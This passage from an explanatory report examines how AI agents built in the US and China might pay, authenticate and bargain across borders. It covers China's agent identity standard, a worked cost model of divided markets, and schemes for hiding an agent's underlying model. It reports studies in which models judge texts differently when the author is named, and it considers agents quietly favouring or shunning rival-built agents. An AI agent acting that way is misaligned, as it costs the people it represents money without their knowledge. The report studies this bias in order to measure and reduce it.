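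In these purchases, an American network carried payments from a Chinese company's agent. Neither announcement names the model on either side, so the purchases don't show that a Chinese-built agent can close a deal with an American-built one.

Inside mainland China, agents pay through a more separate system. Alipay developed its Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol with Chinese partners, including the Qwen app and Alibaba Cloud, as The Paypers' *Alipay rolls out the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol in China* reported. In August, the Payment and Clearing Association of China, which the central bank supervises, issued rules for its members' agent payments. Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* lists the main ones:

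- Members must verify agents as well as customers, and agree with users on who bears which losses.
- Licensed institutions must handle accounts, transactions and settlement.
- Members must file records with the association before they launch a service.

An American company that wanted its agents to pay inside China would probably need a licensed Chinese partner. But the licensing rules concern who handles the money, and would apply equally to an agent running on Qwen or on Claude.

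#### Messages can cross, but identity may not

*AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, says that the country wrote its own standard because MCP and A2A have not won general agreement and do not fully meet the industry's needs. More than 70 companies helped write the Chinese standard.

However, Chinese engineers still work with the American-designed protocols. At a September meeting in Shanghai, an Alibaba Cloud engineer presented work on messaging between agents that included MCP and A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Safety, Messaging & Open Source Agents at AAIF Shanghai Meetup*. A Huawei speaker described a registry to help agents in different systems find one another.

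Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei have also proposed a protocol to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Their draft, *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), divides the system into an "Agent Domain" and an "Interconnection Services Domain", almost the same terms as in China's national standard. This fits SESEC's forecast that China would develop its protocols at home and then propose them to international bodies. But anyone can submit such a draft, and the task force may not adopt it.

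Identity checks are the most likely source of a real barrier to dealings between agents across borders. Under the Chinese standard, a registration provider checks each agent, gives it a unique code and can later suspend or revoke it. Two agents must verify each other's identity before they interact. The state broadcaster CCTV described this as a unified system for all agents (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*).

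The standard is voluntary for now, but China's standards body plans to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may soon need one. It's unclear whether an Ohio retailer's agent counts as operating in China when it messages a factory in Zhejiang. If it does, a Chinese registrar could decide whether the agent may contact the factory.

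Such a rule would still not divide agents into blocs by their developers' country, because the retailer would need a code even if its agent ran on Qwen. That division would happen only if registrars refused codes to American-built agents, or if American rules forbade companies from applying for codes.

### Bargaining between agents from different families

Agents that can exchange messages may still bargain badly. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen in negotiations over consumer goods. The models got significantly different results for the people they represented, so a user with a weaker agent could lose money to a user with a stronger one.

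This is a gap in skill. A weak Qwen agent would presumably also lose to a strong Qwen agent, and goodwill between the two countries' agents would not help the weak agent's owner. To find out whether agents bargain worse with partners from the rival country, researchers have to measure something other than price.

Suppose the factory would accept anything above $9 for a lamp, and the retailer would pay up to $10. At any price in between, the two together gain $1. If the factory bargains better, it might raise the price from $9.50 to $9.80, but this only transfers 30 cents from the retailer to the factory. If the talks fail, the entire $1 gain is lost. The useful measure is therefore how often agents fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both.

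Even this number needs a fair comparison. In these invented results, each cell is the share of possible deals that a pair of agents closed:

| | American-built seller | Chinese-built seller |
|---|---|---|
| American-built buyer | 90% | 80% |
| Chinese-built buyer | 80% | 70% |

Chinese-built sellers close 10 points fewer deals than American-built sellers with both kinds of buyer, so the gap in the first row doesn't show that American-built buyers hold back from Chinese-built sellers. The mixed pairs average 80%, exactly halfway between the two same-country pairs, so mixing doesn't lower the share of deals closed. If the mixed pairs had closed only 72%, skill alone would not explain the 8-point shortfall.

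That 8-point shortfall could still come from clashing habits rather than a reaction to the builders' names. One family's agents might open with extreme offers, for instance, which the other's might take as refusals. To find out, the researchers would need to repeat the talks with the names hidden. If the shortfall vanished, the agents were reacting to the names. If it remained, the cause would be clashing habits, which a standard form for offers might fix.

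Zhu and colleagues' comparison of bargaining results does not settle this. Del Giudice and colleagues hid and shuffled model names, but their agents were voting for leaders, not trading.

### What a divided market would cost

Suppose four lamp factories use American-built agents and four use Chinese-built ones. Each factory's cost of making a lamp is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. How much does a buyer lose if its agent deals with only one group?

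If *n* costs fall at random between 0 and 1, they cut that range into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length. The lowest cost is at the end of the first gap, so on average it is 1/(*n* + 1). The expected lowest cost is 1/9, or about 0.11, with all eight factories available, and 1/5, or 0.20, with only four. The division therefore adds about 0.09, or 9% of the range.

To express this in dollars, we let the cost of making a lamp range from $5 to $15. For the table, we assume the buyer pays exactly that cost.

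| Sellers in buyer's bloc | Sellers in other bloc | Cheapest lamp in whole market | Cheapest lamp in own bloc | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $6.11 | $7.00 | $0.89 |
| 40 | 40 | $5.12 | $5.24 | $0.12 |
| 7 | 1 | $6.11 | $6.25 | $0.14 |
| 1 | 7 | $6.11 | $10.00 | $3.89 |

In a large market, division does little harm because each bloc has enough sellers. The last two rows show that division can also hurt one side far more than the other. If most lamp factories used Chinese-built agents, an American buyer that avoided those agents would be in a situation close to the one in the bottom row.

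Mild favouritism costs the buyer much less than complete separation. Suppose the agent in the first row considers all eight factories but chooses one from the other bloc only if it is at least $1 cheaper. The agent then makes a mistake only when the outsider is cheaper by less than $1, so each mistake costs less than $1. On average, the bias costs the buyer about 9 cents a lamp, a tenth of the cost of refusing to deal with outsiders. An owner might never notice so small a loss, so the bias could last, but it would do little harm.

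Buyers usually pay more than a lamp costs to make. When sellers compete, the cheapest one needs only to undercut the second cheapest, so the price is close to the second-lowest cost. That cost averages $7.22 with eight factories and $9.00 with four, so the division costs the buyer $1.78 a lamp, or about $3,560 on an order of 2,000. Half of this is waste, because a less efficient factory makes the lamps, and the other half is extra profit for the seller. That profit gives sellers inside a bloc a reason to favor the division and perhaps lobby for it.

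Economists have estimated much larger losses from dividing world trade. In *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023), staff at the International Monetary Fund put the long-run cost at between 0.2% and about 7% of world output, depending on how severe the split was and how easily economies adjusted. These estimates do not carry over to blocs of agents, for several reasons:

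- They assume that goods stop crossing borders or become more expensive to move. If only the agents refused to deal, the Zhejiang factory could switch to an American-built selling agent, or a person could send an email.
- They cover whole economies, where a missing part can hold up production in many other industries. The lamp example covers one purchase.
- They count trade between countries. Blocs of agents could also block trade within one, for example if an Ohio supplier's Claude agent avoided an Ohio retailer's Qwen agent.

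Blocs of agents may cost less than a trade war, since replacing a model is easier than moving a factory. But the trade estimates could not include losses within countries, which would grow as more American firms adopted Chinese models.

#### Dealings with no second seller

Outside trade, an agent may have no alternative partner. If a shipping company's agent can't get a form accepted by the Chinese customs authority's agent, the company has no other Chinese customs authority to use. The resulting delay can cost far more than paying slightly more for a lamp.

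Some cross-border work also requires many agents to agree. For example, health agencies in ten countries might each have an agent that reviews reports of a new disease, and the ten agents might have to agree on a joint warning. This resembles the voting games of Del Giudice and colleagues, in which showing the agents one another's model families raised the number of tokens used per successful decision by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. That result may not carry over to health agencies, since their agents would have real evidence to argue about. But it suggests that such projects should be careful about showing model names even when every government involved wants to cooperate.

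### Who should know which model an agent runs on

Researchers and policy writers give seemingly conflicting advice about disclosure. Del Giudice and colleagues would hide model names from the agents. Balafoutis and his co-authors in The Strategist want democratic governments to require companies to disclose which models their products are built on, IANS reported. Germani and Spitale found that naming an author changes how models judge a text. In its account of their study, the University of Zurich suggests that users ask a model each question twice, once with the source and once without.

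The advice conflicts less than it seems to, because it concerns different recipients of the information. Del Giudice and colleagues worry about what other agents see, while The Strategist's concern is what customers and governments know, so a company can satisfy both.

#### Inside one company

The Ohio retailer could place a program between its purchasing agent and the sellers. The program would record which model each seller's agent declared, then remove the model's name before passing on the offer. The purchasing agent would see only the price, delivery date and seller's record. The program could accept offers only on a form with fixed fields, so that the purchasing agent couldn't guess the model from the writing style.

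Hiding the name can also hide useful information, such as whether a seller's agent runs on a version of a model with a known security flaw. The program could tell the purchasing agent that a seller's software had failed a security test, without saying who built it. It could also enforce a legal ban by removing forbidden sellers before the agent saw the list. The company would then follow a rule about labels without giving the agent any labels to learn from.

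To follow the Zurich advice, the program would ask the agent to rank the offers a second time with the names visible. If the Zhejiang factory came first without names and fourth with them, an employee could look into why. This would roughly double the cost of that step, so the retailer might do it only for large orders or a random sample. The second ranking should happen in a separate conversation so that the agent doesn't remember the names in later deals.

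All this works because one company controls the agent, the program and the records. If an employee leaked the names to the agent, the retailer could find out and stop it.

#### Between rival states

Two rival states would first have to agree on who runs the program. If a Chinese marketplace ran it, American officials might suspect that it secretly showed the names to Chinese sellers' agents, or told Beijing which American companies used which models. Chinese officials would have the same worry about an American marketplace.

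Neither side could easily check the other's declaration, since a factory could change its agent's model after registering it. A useful rule would also have to require companies to disclose which model a product started from. Otherwise, Harvey could declare Tenet as American without mentioning that it started from Kimi K3.

The payment companies are the closest existing thing to an intermediary. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International have customers on both sides and would lose money if the two sides stopped dealing. But they have agreed to verify only whether an agent is trustworthy, which may not require knowing its model. Their governments could also order them to hand over records or exclude certain agents. An inspector from a third country might be more independent, provided both states let it examine the computers that run the agents.

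Cryptography could reduce how much the two sides have to trust an intermediary. Before a deal, the factory would write down which model its agent used, add a long random number and run the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It would give the retailer only the fingerprint, which nobody could use to work out the model's name. If something later went wrong, the factory would reveal the original text, and the retailer would check that it produced the same fingerprint. A match would show that the factory had not changed the text since the deal.

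This would keep the name from both agents during the talks and still leave a record for investigators. But the factory could have written a false statement, since the fingerprint proves only that the text hasn't changed. The factory could also refuse to reveal the text. A deposit that it would lose by refusing might prevent this, but someone both sides trust would have to hold the money.
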